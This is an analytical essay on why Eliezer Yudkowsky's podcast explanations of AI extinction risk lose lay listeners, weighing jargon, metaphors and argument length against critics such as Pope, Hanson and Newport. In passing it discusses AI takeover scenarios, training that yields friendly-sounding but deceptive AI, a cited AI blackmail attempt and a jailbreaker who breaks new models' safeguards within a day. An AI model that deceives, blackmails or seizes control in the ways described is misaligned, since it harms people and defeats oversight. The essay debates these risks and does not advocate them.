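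A week later, the interview with Patel, whose podcast was then called The Lunar Society, produced a plainer case of an unclear phrase. In the LessWrong discussion *Eliezer on The Lunar Society podcast*, one listener gathered that Yudkowsky put more hope in "augmenting humans" than in getting AI to do alignment research, but asked whether that meant higher productivity, new drugs or help with inventing technology. He meant making people more intelligent, which one extra sentence would have made clear. Another reader wished he had spent the time writing a complete paper, with references and definitions, that critics could cite and attack.

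### EconTalk and the five-minute case

*Culture War Roundup for the week of May 8, 2023* (2023) is a thread on The Motte, a debate forum where many members know LessWrong's ideas well. One listener there was mostly convinced of the danger from AI but still called the EconTalk interview a "train wreck". They objected partly to Yudkowsky's habit of answering a question with a question. They were also sure that he "came off as a crank to anyone who was new to him", the reaction Yudkowsky had predicted in his 2007 essay for speakers who leave out too many steps.

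The listener advised him to prepare an explanation of about five minutes, without jargon that an average member of Congress wouldn't know, and to practise it on people who have never heard of him, know no mathematics or programming and haven't read the Sequences. The host could then question any part they doubted, and he could fill in the gaps. The listener thought he had done this very well with Patel, who knew more about the subject than Roberts and asked better questions. But every show has some listeners who are new to the ideas, and a guest has about five minutes before they "press 'next'".

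At 150 words a minute, five minutes is 750 words, or a little over 100 for each of the seven steps. That's enough to state each step with one example, but not to answer objections. The most useful part of the proposal is probably the practice on strangers, because a stranger might ask why a machine would want anything at all, while a word list only helps the speaker avoid terms like "utility function". People nod along to things they haven't understood, so the speaker would learn more by asking the stranger to explain the argument back.

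Some commenters doubted that a better explanation would help. One thought Yudkowsky could already give a tight argument, but that a critic would only need to press for details because it lacked specifics. Another compared AI doom proponents unfavourably with scientists who ask for money to track asteroids. Those scientists can point to a foreseeable danger, look for particular collisions and run small experiments. This commenter wanted evidence, which plainer wording wouldn't provide. To answer, proponents would have to explain why they can't name the AI's moves in advance (step 6) and why small experiments might not reveal the danger (step 7).

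Someone who replied in the thread did press "next". They loved EconTalk but had skipped the episode, as they did whenever the description or the first few minutes put them off. They skipped it because they were tired of hearing about AI doom, which had never convinced them, and not because of jargon. They wanted to hear about an exciting future instead of "some bullshit about paperclips".

A LessWrong member who thought the interview was one of Yudkowsky's better ones read the comments from EconTalk's own listeners and found the reaction "mixed at best". The member could follow Yudkowsky because they had read the Sequences, but many of the commenters seemed not to have read them. The member doubted that anyone could close such a gap in an hour and suggested a series like *Wired* magazine's, in which an expert explains a subject at five levels of difficulty. But the member also noticed that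 listeners who said they had read the Sequences weren't persuaded by Yudkowsky's specific arguments either, which missing background can't easily explain.

EconTalk interviewed the economist Tyler Cowen the same month. He argued that the people worried about AI needed to make a more convincing case, according to the episode description he shared in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (Cowen, 2023). This differs from asking them to speak more plainly, although a listener who had found Yudkowsky hard to follow might well have agreed.

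Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, shares much of Yudkowsky's concern. In *AI #11* (2023), he calls the deeper parts of the Patel interview "for advanced users" and recommends that people first watch Yudkowsky's interview with Logan Bartlett, who asked questions and then let him answer. Mowshowitz thinks the best single point for most people is probably the question of why something smarter than us wouldn't become our overlord. He reports that many people understand it at once.

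The overlord question contains no jargon, but it leaves out most of the argument. Someone may agree that a smarter machine could take over and still wonder why it would want to. One of Mowshowitz's readers objected in a similar way to the claim, in another passage, that nobody could align an already superintelligent system because it wouldn't let them. The reader replied that this "starts about three steps in", and that you first have to show that keeping the system under control won't be enough, that it will have goals of its own and that it will want to keep them. These correspond roughly to steps 6, 2 and 5.

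Another comment on *AI #11* is among the few that object to a particular word, in this case "alignment". Yudkowsky defines it as the whole problem of making advanced AI turn out well, which would include keeping it under control. The commenter wrote that alignment sounds to most people like an alternative to control. They compared Yudkowsky's usage to defining a dog as a pet that either barks or meows, and then being surprised when people get confused.

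### From technical terms to metaphors

Yudkowsky could avoid technical terms by using comparisons, but these drew complaints of their own. *Too Many Metaphors* is a LessWrong member's account of listening to a four-hour debate between Yudkowsky and the physicist Stephen Wolfram. The member, who had spent several months studying AI safety for a research project, thought Yudkowsky made some important points but felt that metaphors obscured most of what he said. For example, Yudkowsky compared advanced AI to the European settlers in America, who wanted gold and killed people while getting it. Others on the research project, who had read less, often cited such comparisons and talk of tiny robots as reasons to dismiss him. The member wanted Yudkowsky to explain orthogonality and instrumental convergence directly.

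The member then tried to put the problem simply and wrote that "current utility functions" don't aim at values that treat humans as morally important. A reader objected that the public would reject this because they don't know what a utility function is, and that AI experts would reject it because they know today's systems don't have one in the technical sense. The member accepted the criticism and rewrote the sentence to say that developers don't necessarily train AI systems to pursue goals that treat people as morally valuable.

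Further down, the same member describes trying to explain the danger to their father. They talked about misaligned AI, the limits of current methods and the unintended effects of pursuing a goal at large scale. The father concluded that giving powerful tools to people whose values differed from his was risky, but didn't threaten humanity's existence. He was still picturing a person in charge of the tool, so the member explained that the AI itself might pursue the wrong goal, and added that people who build a road through an anthill don't hate the ants. The father found the metaphor helpful once he knew which point it illustrated.

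Other replies defended metaphors more generally. One person had found ideas like orthogonality completely new and hard to grasp at first, and said the comparisons had made them easier. Another had studied the subject for more than a year and still couldn't get it across to friends in a university IT faculty, so they thought critics were underestimating how hard it was to explain.

By the time Ezra Klein interviewed him for The Ezra Klein Show in October 2025, Yudkowsky was using few technical terms. One question in the episode description was why he thinks he hasn't persuaded more people, and some viewers had their own explanations. A LessWrong member who read the comments under the video found many people who thought Yudkowsky was too confusing, that he answered everything "too technically or with metaphors" and that his sentences were hard to follow. Another member's friend, a fan of Klein,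 volunteered that he hadn't understood what Yudkowsky was saying. The member agreed that Yudkowsky kept turning to analogies with no obvious connection to the question.

Nobody in the LessWrong discussion named a word that viewers hadn't known. One member thought the problem was Yudkowsky's comparison between AI training and evolution. The comparison had persuaded this member because they were used to thinking about the world in terms of evolution. Most people learned about evolution at school and rarely use it to explain anything else. They probably know the basic idea, but may never have considered that a simple process of selection can produce a creature with aims of its own, or that those aims can differ from what the process selected for. Without that background, a remark about ancestors and sugar seems to have little to do with computers.

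An example from the news caused a similar problem. Yudkowsky mentioned a boy whose chatbot had encouraged him to kill himself, to make the point that nobody had programmed it to do so, which supports step 3. One viewer responded by recommending interviews with the boy's parents and pointing out that he had died. A LessWrong member remarked that most people telling the story would at least have mentioned his death. The viewer understood the words and knew the news story, but seems to have missed Yudkowsky's point.

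So the complaint had changed since 2023. Listeners still needed to know the premises behind the technical terms even when speakers dropped the terms, and an analogy could make a missing premise just as hard to notice as a term could.

### Listeners who followed the argument

By contrast, one member of an effective altruism forum called a video interview the most accessible in-depth introduction to Yudkowsky's thinking they had seen. They said it taught them his views more efficiently than his written posts and was much easier to engage with, "though not very easy".

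Opinions of the Klein interview differed sharply even on LessWrong. One member thought it "pretty much the ideal Yudkowsky interview" for outsiders, because Klein was sceptical but sympathetic and didn't let the conversation get stuck on one point. The member planned to send it to several people who doubted the danger. Asked about the other discussion, where people had reported confused viewers, the member said they had not seen it and added a link. Another reply said that a girlfriend's boss had started with no fixed opinion and found the interview convincing, but this is a third-hand report about one listener, much like the account of the friend who got lost.

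The Williamson interview on Modern Wisdom the same month got a warmer reception. One LessWrong member called it the best explanation of the dangers they had seen from Yudkowsky and thought his analogies had become sharper. Another found the analogies very easy to understand and couldn't remember him mentioning evolution.

Several of these analogies closely fit a single step. For step 3, he compared AI companies to makers of farm equipment, because they build the machinery that grows an AI but don't design the crop. For step 5, he pointed out that people don't hate orangutans but clear their forests for palm oil anyway. For step 6, he described Aztecs on the coast who see a ship bigger than any they could build. One asks how many warriors it could hold and is sure the Aztecs can win. Another wonders whether people who can build such a ship might also have better weapons, perhaps a stick that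 makes a noise and knocks you down, but someone objects that they wouldn't know how to make a stick like that. Listeners need almost no background to follow that story, but they won't learn from it why an AI would be hostile or indifferent.

The praise came from people who already knew the argument's seven steps and could tell at once which one the orangutans illustrate, so it is only weak evidence that Williamson's audience understood the argument.

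### Comment threads as evidence

Most of the claims that lay listeners got lost also come from insiders guessing how outsiders felt. The writer on The Motte was "sure" that Yudkowsky seemed like a crank to newcomers but didn't quote any. These guesses may still have some value as evidence, because people who know a subject tend to overestimate how much others understand, as Newton's tappers did. But people who find an argument convincing also have a motive to blame its presentation when others aren't convinced, because the alternative is that the argument has a weakness.

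The newcomers' own questions are better evidence because the newcomers themselves identified what they were missing. But the one who discussed von Neumann also compared several numerical methods for finding the peak of a function, which few lay listeners could do. Someone who had lost track of the whole conversation would have struggled to write such a precise question. The questions therefore show where attentive and fairly technical listeners got stuck, and others may have got stuck much earlier.

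It's also hard to tell from a bad review whether the listener failed to understand the guest, disagreed with him or disliked him. Some people judge the speaker more than the argument. In *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*, the commentator Richard Hanania describes his rule of trusting "smart-seeming arrogant doomers". It clashed with another of his rules, to trust the economist Robin Hanson, who puts the chance that a rapid AI takeoff ends the world below 1%. A listener with rules like these could accept or reject Yudkowsky's conclusion without following his argument.

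No one can tell from the comments how many listeners got lost, either. Suppose a million people hear an interview and 100,000 of them can't follow it. If one in 100 of the confused listeners complains and one in 1,000 of the others writes something favourable, there will be 1,000 complaints and 900 favourable comments, even though nine in ten listeners had no trouble. If instead half the audience gets lost, but nearly all of them just switch off and only one in 10,000 complains, there will be 50 complaints and 500 favourable comments. The EconTalk fan who skipped the episode mentioned it only because someone on another website had started a discussion, and most people who turn off a podcast probably never tell anyone why.

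## The defence that the argument needs time and exact terms

A better-prepared guest might also have lost many listeners if the argument is hard to explain in the time a podcast allows. The best support for this comes from a long online conversation between Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Richard Ngo, which MIRI published in November 2021. Ngo knew the field well. After 85 minutes, he tried to restate one part of Yudkowsky's view, that doing mathematics, doing alignment research and taking over the world all draw on the same deep ways of solving problems. Yudkowsky still corrected him, saying he was mostly concerned with what would happen first with methods like today's, and less with what is possible in principle. When Ngo later asked him to summarize Ngo's position, Yudkowsky doubted that he could do so fairly.

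If two specialists need that long to discuss one part of the argument, a lay listener is unlikely to absorb all seven steps during a commute. But we can't tell from the conversation whether the difficulty came from the subject or from Yudkowsky's explanation. He said that he hadn't had much luck explaining this point to other people either, and that some things "defeat my abilities as an explainer". He was also avoiding his usual terms because he thought they had confused people.

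### Different sticking points

In a request added to the published conversation, Yudkowsky asked readers not to summarize it by naming his "main" idea or "primary" argument, because everyone starts with different sticking points and he changes what he says drastically to match. In the old days people got stuck on orthogonality, on instrumental convergence or on whether superintelligence was possible. By 2021 most people close to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, were getting stuck elsewhere. He suggested writing "Eliezer replied that" instead of "Eliezer's main reply is", because calling a reply his main one means guessing at what he thinks matters most.

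He gave a similar explanation in September 2025 to Liron Shapira, who hosts the YouTube show Doom Debates. He said that people expect superintelligence to turn out well for many different reasons, and each wants to know why he hasn't answered the one that seems obvious to them. In 2012, for example, Holden Karnofsky, a leading effective altruist, was surprised that MIRI hadn't considered simply building AI that doesn't pursue goals.

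This is a good reason to ask listeners what they think before explaining anything, but it doesn't justify leaving out a premise. In the same interview, Shapira, who has read Yudkowsky since 2007, summed up the danger in two points: intelligence can go far beyond the human level, and the world's infrastructure isn't secure. Yudkowsky replied that Shapira had left out something "fairly prominent", that superintelligences end up wanting to hurt us by default and that it's hard to make them not do so. Even a devoted reader can leave out steps 3 and 4 of the seven when he shortens the argument. Yudkowsky restored them in one sentence, and every audience needs to hear it, wherever its members get stuck.

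Guessing where a listener will get stuck can also backfire. Yudkowsky went into his conversation with Ngo with theories about where Ngo would disagree. When he reread it, he noticed that he had looked evasive because he kept pursuing those theories when he should have been answering questions. Ngo could at least steer him back, but a podcast audience can't, and the host may be stuck at a different step from most listeners.

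Adams partly avoided this problem on Bankless by asking questions for "the 10-year-old in me", because he suspected that many listeners had the same questions. For instance, he asked why people couldn't build a lot of good AIs to fight the bad one. Yudkowsky answered plainly that nobody knows how to build a good one. He also offered to return and take questions from listeners, which could show where they were stuck.

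The lack of a main argument also frustrates critics. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu write in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025) that they want to engage with people who say their work will destroy the world, but that there is "no standard argument to respond to". They do mention Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which sets out a single case from start to finish. Yudkowsky told Shapira that a compact account satisfying everyone "remains impossible", and referred readers with further objections to the book's online supplement. A podcast guest could do much the same by stating every step briefly and letting the host choose which ones to argue about.

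### Ideas that are hard to shorten

Adams also asked on Bankless why we see no superintelligences when we look at the stars. Yudkowsky replied that they are too far away, citing Robin Hanson's argument about "grabby aliens", civilizations that spread rapidly through space. He said he couldn't do the argument justice and told listeners to look it up. He added that there was no very good way to simplify either it or zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that they know a secret without revealing it.

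He then tried anyway, with the example of several locks of very different difficulty and so little time that anyone who opens them all must have been lucky. Those who succeed will have spent about the same time on each lock.

This is true, though few people would guess it. Suppose burglars have one hour to open two locks, one after the other, by trying combinations at random. The first lock takes ten hours on average and the second takes a thousand. About one burglar in 20,000 opens both in time. Those who succeed spend, on average, about 20 minutes on the easy lock and 20 minutes on the hard one, because anyone who needs much longer for either runs out of time.

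Yudkowsky called this the core of Hanson's argument for how far away the aliens are, but it includes nothing about distance. The locks stand for unlikely steps in evolution. Yudkowsky conveyed that one clever idea, but to understand grabby aliens, a listener would still need to know how the timing of those steps on Earth is evidence of how many there were, how their number affects when civilizations appear, and how to get from there to the distance between civilizations. Neither host tried to restate the argument, and Adams went on to ask whether a good outcome was possible.

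That doesn't prove the argument can't be shortened, since he was improvising and used only a few sentences. Cryptographers explain zero-knowledge proofs to children with a story about a cave with a secret door. Listeners also didn't need the explanation. Yudkowsky said the aliens' absence had little to do with his case about AI, so "they're too far away" would have been enough.

Earlier in the interview, Yudkowsky had explained superintelligence more successfully because he started from an idea his audience of cryptocurrency investors knew, the efficient market hypothesis. It holds that prices already reflect what traders know, and these investors accept that they can't reliably predict next week's price of Microsoft shares better than the market can. Yudkowsky said a superintelligence would have that kind of advantage over all of humanity in everything, including choosing what to do. Adams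 took this to mean it would know all our moves in advance. Yudkowsky corrected him, saying it would have good estimates of our moves and would have worked out replies to them. Adams's restatement was wrong in one detail, but it gave Yudkowsky something specific to correct, which he never got for the locks.

Yudkowsky also doesn't think a difficult argument excuses a speaker from finding an easier one. He advised Shapira's viewers to first work out what convinces them. If that is too technical for an audience, he said, they have to look for more accessible arguments that lead to the same conclusion.

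### Words that change their meaning

Insiders also have reason to prefer special terms because other people use the ordinary ones to mean something else. Yudkowsky complained on Bankless that a company can easily hire people to work on "AI safety" and then treat the job as keeping its chatbot from using bad language. A listener who knows the term from news stories about offensive chatbots could easily misunderstand a guest who uses it.

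Experts have mixed up these names too. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recalls a talk by Scott Aaronson, a leading quantum computing expert who took leave from his university in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. Aaronson admitted that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" were more or less the same. He had since learned that the two communities "despise each other".

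"Alignment" seemed a safer choice at first. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety* traces it to "the value alignment problem", from a 2014 essay by the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Yudkowsky adopted the shorter term in 2015, and by 2018 it was in the name of a specialist forum. According to *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, a critical essay, doom proponents moved to "alignment" after people with lesser worries took over "safety", and then lost "alignment" in the same way. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* quotes a researcher who said, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and remarks that five years earlier the researcher might have said the opposite.

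Yudkowsky then tried a name that nobody else would want, "AI notkilleveryoneism". legost.in's *AI notkilleveryoneism*, which copies an entry from the online dictionary Wiktionary, says he coined it in 2023 but gives no first use. MIRI (2023) had used it on its website by 21 March, in a post about a kind of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem". The author evidently felt that readers would need the old word as well. The dictionary entry also uses an older term, defining the new one as "AI safety".

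The name "notkilleveryoneism" didn't catch on. LessWrong's *Terminology / Jargon (meta)* lists a post called "'notkilleveryoneism' sounds dumb". The word also commits people to a very strong claim, so someone who expects an AI to seize power but leave some humans alive can't honestly use it. Still, a lay listener could probably guess what it means, unlike "alignment".

The shifting meanings of these words are a real problem, but mainly for people who need a name for a field, a job or a research grant. A podcast guest can say "I think AI will kill everyone" without using the name. The harm may also be limited. *“Alignment” and “Safety”, part one* concludes that confusing uses of "AI safety" haven't damaged the discussion too badly, but predicts more trouble with "alignment".

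Yudkowsky told Shapira about a subtler change. A Twitter user known as Pliny gets past the safeguards of every new AI model within 24 hours of its release. Yudkowsky said people would have thought that a terribly pessimistic forecast fifteen years ago, but now they take it for granted. They now expect safety methods to do only what those methods can already do. So when a company calls its chatbot aligned, listeners may conclude that engineers have nearly solved the problem, while Yudkowsky is talking about controlling an AI far more capable than its makers. Shapira compared judging future AI by current chatbots to studying a baby tiger to predict how the adult will behave.

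People also misunderstand alignment as a question of whose morality an AI should follow. Yudkowsky therefore likes to describe it with a task that involves no moral dispute: make a second strawberry identical to this one, cell by cell, without destroying the world. When Shapira called this cloning a strawberry, Yudkowsky objected that "it's copying, it's xeroxing". The distinction matters because the example is about controlling a powerful AI, so the task must be hard enough to require one. Strawberry plants clone themselves by sending out runners, whereas copying a strawberry cell by cell would take an AI able to invent new biotechnology.

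A speaker sometimes needs an exact word, but it can be an everyday one. At other times precision only slows the explanation. When Shapira compared dangerous AI to a pile of uranium reaching the critical point, Yudkowsky spent almost two minutes on the difference between "delayed critical" and "prompt critical", including the 0.65% of neutrons that separates them. Most listeners needed to know only that a small increase can make a working reactor explode.

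### More time

The effective altruism forum member who learned more from a video than from Yudkowsky's posts was praising the four-hour interview with Patel. The member also wanted someone to collect exchanges from such conversations, because they show the thinking behind the claims. The listener on The Motte who disliked the EconTalk interview also preferred Patel's, which is about three times as long. The same listener proposed a five-minute explanation, but the section that Patel identifies as the crux in his notes for the Dwarkesh Podcast lasts 69 minutes.

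Yudkowsky's two accounts of nanotechnology, the engineering of machines from individual molecules, suggest how extra time can help. On Bankless, he raced through a scenario in which an AI emails instructions to laboratories, has someone mix the proteins they send, and produces "diamondoid bacteria" that kill everyone at once. Hoffman, a co-host, said they had rushed through several concepts and asked to go back over them. When the subject came up with Shapira, Yudkowsky worried that some viewers had been "left very far behind", so he stopped to explain it for about four minutes. He said that a blade of grass is already a solar-powered factory that copies itself. Flesh and diamond both contain carbon, he explained, but weak bonds hold most flesh together, while much stronger ones make diamond hard. An engineer who could build living things with the stronger bonds could make them tougher than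 anything that evolved.

The second version is much easier to follow, but it would have fitted into the Bankless interview, which found room for grabby aliens.

The favourable comments don't show that length itself made the difference. The forum member was comparing a conversation with essays, so a shorter conversation might have pleased them just as much. The Motte listener gave some of the credit to Patel's questions. A long interview also risks losing its audience. If one in ten of the remaining listeners stops every half hour, only 58% will still be listening when Patel's crux begins and 46% when it ends, unless they follow his advice and skip ahead.

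Guests and hosts can also spend the extra time on the wrong background. Shapira devoted most of the first 48 minutes to Yudkowsky's life and his ideas about rationality, including what counts as evidence and how people argue backwards from a conclusion, before turning to why AI is dangerous. Those ideas may help listeners judge an argument, but a listener who thinks programmers type in an AI's goals would still lack a premise needed to follow the case for AI danger.

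Yudkowsky told Shapira that he had changed his strategy because, after ChatGPT, the public often seemed wiser about AI than the academics and industry people he'd been talking to. He had always expected the public to be even less sensible. Shapira said the same of his in-laws, who have "zero background" and readily agree that AI is scary and might take over. They evidently didn't need four hours or the word "orthogonality" to reach that view. But they may have reached it without any of the seven steps, and we can't tell from their agreement whether they could follow Yudkowsky's reasons for it.

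## The objection that the gap is disagreement, not misunderstanding

Shapira's in-laws accepted the danger without any background, while some people who know the background well reject it. Those informed sceptics are the main reason to doubt that inferential distance explains much. If the argument for doom is weak, a clearer explanation will make its weak points easier to find, and a speaker who blames the audience's missing background never has to look for them. Yudkowsky predicted in a 2007 essay that a speaker who skips steps will sound like a crank, but so will a speaker with a bad argument. An audience's scepticism is therefore not evidence that the argument was good and only the explanation was poor.

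### Hanson's observation about small groups

Robin Hanson has argued with Yudkowsky about AI since they shared a blog in the late 2000s. In his 2023 interview with Hanania, he said that when a small group comes to believe something most people find unlikely, its members usually work out the details, invent terms and hold meetings. Outsiders, he said, learn none of this and ask only whether the idea makes sense at all. His example was the "9/11 truthers", who want to discuss a particular building or piece of testimony when everyone else is still asking whether such a conspiracy is plausible.

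Insiders then complain that nobody has dealt with their evidence. A few obscure outsiders do study it, but insiders care more about famous people, whose dismissals at least bring attention. Because the famous person plainly hasn't learned the details, insiders take the dismissal as a sign that they are right and neglected. Hanson made a similar complaint in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). He said that when someone prominent makes a quip on a conference panel, people worried about AI rush to explain what the person has missed, while leaving longer and more careful criticisms unanswered. Hanson wrote some of those criticisms, so he isn't neutral. Yudkowsky had also argued at length with several informed opponents by 2023, including Ngo.

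Outsiders who attack only the broad claim may have good reason to. Hanson's own main objection is broad. He told Hanania that throughout history, any one innovation or organization has changed a small part of the world fairly slowly. The doom scenario requires a single project to outgrow everything else before anyone can react, and to develop quite different priorities along the way. A corporation is already more capable than any individual and can improve itself, yet no corporation has taken over the world. A listener could share Hanson's estimate of under 1% without refuting any single step, because giving each of the seven steps even odds, assuming the ones before it, yields 0.5^7, or about 0.8%.

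Still, a broad objection can miss what only the details would reveal. Hanania pointed out that people improve their world far faster than chimpanzees do, so something smarter than people might outpace us in the same way. Hanson replied that investing in the smartest companies doesn't beat the market. That comparison covers only differences among humans, but Hanania was asking about a mind outside the human range.

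### An insider answers the Bankless interview

Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, cited Hanson's observation in 2023 to explain why he was writing a long reply to the Bankless interview. He had noticed that optimists seldom addressed Yudkowsky's specific arguments, so he went through the interview claim by claim. He put the chance of doom at around 5%, and because he had read all of the Sequences and *AGI Ruin*, it's hard to attribute his disagreement to unfamiliar vocabulary.

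Yudkowsky had described the possible minds as a giant sphere with all of humanity in one tiny corner. Pope thought this picture was misleading because few learning methods work well and developers train their AIs mostly on human writing. He expected the minds they build in the near future to be much more alike, and more like ours, than the sphere suggests. He also objected to the strawberry task, arguing that nobody could raise a child to care only about copying a strawberry, and that training works best with many examples of the desired behaviour. There are plenty of examples of people behaving decently, but practically none of people copying strawberries.

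Pope also rejected Yudkowsky's comparison with computer security. He argued that hackers adapt to a defence until it stops working, but a training process isn't trying to defeat the people who run it. A LessWrong member answered that the AI it produces might try to defeat them. Pope agreed that a misaligned AI would be an opponent, but he thought researchers should concentrate on not creating one.

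Yudkowsky replied that the post was "kinda long" and asked for its strongest point. Pope chose a passage about self-improvement. On Bankless, Yudkowsky had contrasted current AI with a system that "gets smarter as you run it", as people do over their lives. Pope took him to mean that AI systems don't become better learners during training, and cited research showing that they do. Yudkowsky called this a complete misunderstanding. He had meant that GPT-4 doesn't get smarter each time someone uses it. Pope admitted that this reading had never occurred to him and added the correction to his post, but argued that the corrected claim was also wrong. He said developers could let a model learn continuously, but this would cost more and let users feed it bad data, and existing systems that learn this way aren't dramatically more efficient.

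So a reader of the entire Sequences had misunderstood Yudkowsky, and clearing up the misunderstanding didn't end the disagreement.

Yudkowsky was also surprised that anyone would examine an unrehearsed podcast for a lay audience, and suggested picking an item from *AGI Ruin* instead. Pope had done so seven months earlier, and that post had drawn less than 5% of the comment activity that the podcast critique drew in a day. Another member pointed out that the podcast never mentioned *AGI Ruin*, LessWrong or the Sequences, so a listener had no way of finding them. Proponents can reasonably want critics to address their best work, but if they send every critic of the short version to the long one, lay listeners are left with a version nobody will defend in detail.

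### Evolution as a guide to AI training

Yudkowsky supports step 3 of the seven with a comparison to evolution, and Pope most wanted an answer to his criticism of that comparison. On Bankless, Yudkowsky said that evolution selected people for spreading their genes, and they ended up wanting ice cream. The sucralose example makes the same point.

Pope replied that evolution changes only genes, which set up a brain and its rewards. The brain then learns for itself during one lifetime. AI training, by contrast, directly adjusts the numbers that store what the system has learned, which correspond to the connections in the brain. He compared evolution's task to landing a plane at a particular airport by changing only the shape of its fuselage at take-off. If evolution missed its target under those conditions, that is weak evidence that trainers, who can adjust the controls throughout the flight,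 will miss theirs.

Pope also denied that ice cream is an example of training gone wrong. When someone eats it, their brain rewards them and they want more, which is how reward normally works. People alive today grew up with ice cream and their brains learned from it; they didn't learn to eat on the ancient savannah and then encounter it. By contrast, the worry about AI is that one system will learn in one setting and then behave badly in another. For Pope, the lesson of ice cream is not to reward an AI for bad actions. He admitted that this isn't easy, because developers often use a learned reward system and don't know exactly what it favours.

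One LessWrong member asked whether Pope was assuming a perfect reward. Another argued that when an AI keeps learning in the real world, its makers have chosen the mechanism that hands out rewards but not the individual rewards, which puts them in the same position as evolution. If that's right, the comparison to evolution becomes more useful once AIs keep learning after release, which is the ability Pope and Yudkowsky had been talking past each other about.

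Yudkowsky and Soares give a fuller reply in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), part of their book's online supplement. They agree that evolution and AI training differ, but think the differences make matters worse. Evolution had to fit its designs into about 750 megabytes of DNA, which left no room for a complete guide to deception. The simplest way to make people look like good friends was to make some of them really care about their friends. AI training can store vast numbers of separate patterns, so it can produce friendly conversation without anything like friendship behind it. They compare this to a model predicting what drunk people will say without getting drunk.

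Both sides therefore rely on the same fact, that training shapes an AI in far more detail than genes shape a brain. Pope concludes that this gives trainers more control over what an AI ends up wanting, while Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that there are more ways for training to produce an AI that says the right things without wanting the right things.

Barnett and colleagues repeat Pope's distinction and suggest human learning as a closer comparison. A child who grows up where everyone thinks it immoral to charge interest on loans will very probably think so too. But that child has inherited human social instincts, and whether an AI would have anything comparable is disputed. However, Yudkowsky and Soares's reply weakens their own comparison. If the differences are large enough to make friendship less likely in an AI than in a person, we can't predict how AI training will turn out from the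 ice cream example alone. In the dialogue *The Standard Analogy*, a character accepts the differences but says they aren't relevant to the lessons he draws. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent* would replace natural selection in the comparison with a breeder, who can at least see how the animals behave, such as which puppies bite.

Chatbots' good behaviour doesn't settle the argument either. Yudkowsky and Soares consider a chatbot's friendliness weak evidence, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that, by the same logic, a colleague's homemade cookies could be part of a plot to poison the office. But we know a great deal about colleagues from our experience with other people, and we have no such experience with superintelligence. Barnett and colleagues' complaint is stronger when applied to the bad behaviour that Yudkowsky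 and Soares cite as support, such as an AI attempting blackmail. Anyone who explains away the friendly behaviour and counts the blackmail as support needs to specify what result would count against their theory.

A lay listener could understand every term in this dispute and still not know who is right. In his criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, the philosopher Will MacAskill says that comparing AI training to evolution is a good way to give a layperson the gist of it and to show that you don't automatically get what you trained for, but a bad way to show how hard alignment is. A LessWrong member replied that MacAskill had summarized the book's argument inaccurately. A podcast guest could use the comparison to explain that training doesn't always produce what was intended, and offer other evidence for how hard alignment is.

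### Inferential distance as a shield

After rereading Yudkowsky's essays on explanation, a LessWrong reader decided that the idea of inferential distance should guide listeners as well as speakers. If an expert's argument seems to have gaps or sounds ridiculous, the listener should suspect their own lack of background, which the reader thought "much more likely" than "any actual flaw in the argument".

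That depends on the field and on the listener. Suppose, for illustration, that a lay listener sees an apparent gap in half of all sound arguments and in 90% of flawed ones, while an informed listener sees a gap in only 5% of the sound ones.

| Listener and subject | Chance of a flaw beforehand | Chance of a flaw once the listener sees a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lay listener, settled science | 1% | about 2% |
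| Lay listener, disputed subject | 50% | about 64% |
| Informed listener, disputed subject | 50% | about 95% |

The reader's rule works well for someone hearing a biologist explain evolution, because many independent experts have checked the argument and any textbook fills in the missing steps. It fails for a disputed forecast, where a gap in the explanation is modest evidence of a flaw and a good reason to ask a question. A gap is much stronger evidence when people like Pope see it. The speaker's record also matters, and *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* disputes that Yudkowsky's is exceptionally good.

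Even in settled science, the rule only requires the listener to look for the missing step. If they ask for it and still don't get it, "inferential distance" is no longer an excuse. Otherwise any objection can count as proof that the critic hasn't read enough, however much they have read. One comment under the essay by Barnett and colleagues came close to this. They had complained about a lack of empirical evidence, and the commenter replied, with a link, that Yudkowsky had anticipated such demands in the Sequences, which isn't the same as answering them. Someone else gave an actual reason, that some dangerous behaviour may not appear until systems are very capable.

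*Public beliefs vs. Private beliefs* suggests when a speaker may leave a gap unfilled. People can hold a private belief based on experience or reasoning they can't easily explain. Calling a belief public implies that any sensible person who examined the evidence would agree, so the speaker should be ready to defend it. Someone who says only that they personally expect doom could stop there, but proponents who ask governments to act are making a public claim.

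### Newport on the Klein interview

On his podcast, the computer scientist Cal Newport went through Yudkowsky's October 2025 interview with Klein, and he summed up his main objection in *Why Are We Talking About Superintelligence?* (2025). He was astonished that Yudkowsky explained why superintelligence would be bad without first arguing that anyone would succeed in building it. Newport imagined a speaker at a bioethics conference giving an hour-long talk on fences for a cloned Tyrannosaurus. The audience would want to know why the speaker expected to have a Tyrannosaurus.

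Newport disagreed with the usual argument for step 1, which he knew even though Yudkowsky had left it out. The argument is that an AI slightly smarter than people would build a smarter one, and so on. Newport called this a "rhetorical sleight-of-hand" because nobody knew how to build the first AI in the series. As evidence, he wrote that the best coding models struggled to produce anything beyond basic demos. That evidence is now out of date, because coding models can do far more.

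A safety researcher who shared Newport's doubts about language models replied in the comments that superintelligence was still plausible within 20 years, perhaps by some other method. He wrote that if tens of thousands of experts were spending billions on cloning a Tyrannosaurus, people should certainly be giving talks about fences. He also thought Newport had misunderstood a joke. When Klein brought up critics who think progress is stalling, Yudkowsky talked about telling "Johnny-come-lately kids" to get off his lawn. Newport took this to mean that only the original believers could join the discussion. The researcher explained that Yudkowsky was teasing people who know only language models and assume that if those fail, nothing else will work. A fuller explanation would have corrected that mistake, but Newport would still have wanted evidence for step 1.

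### The paraphrase test

One way to tell misunderstanding from disagreement is to ask listeners to restate the argument in words its author would accept before they say whether they agree. Listeners who can't do this need a better explanation, while those who can but still disagree need evidence for the step they reject.

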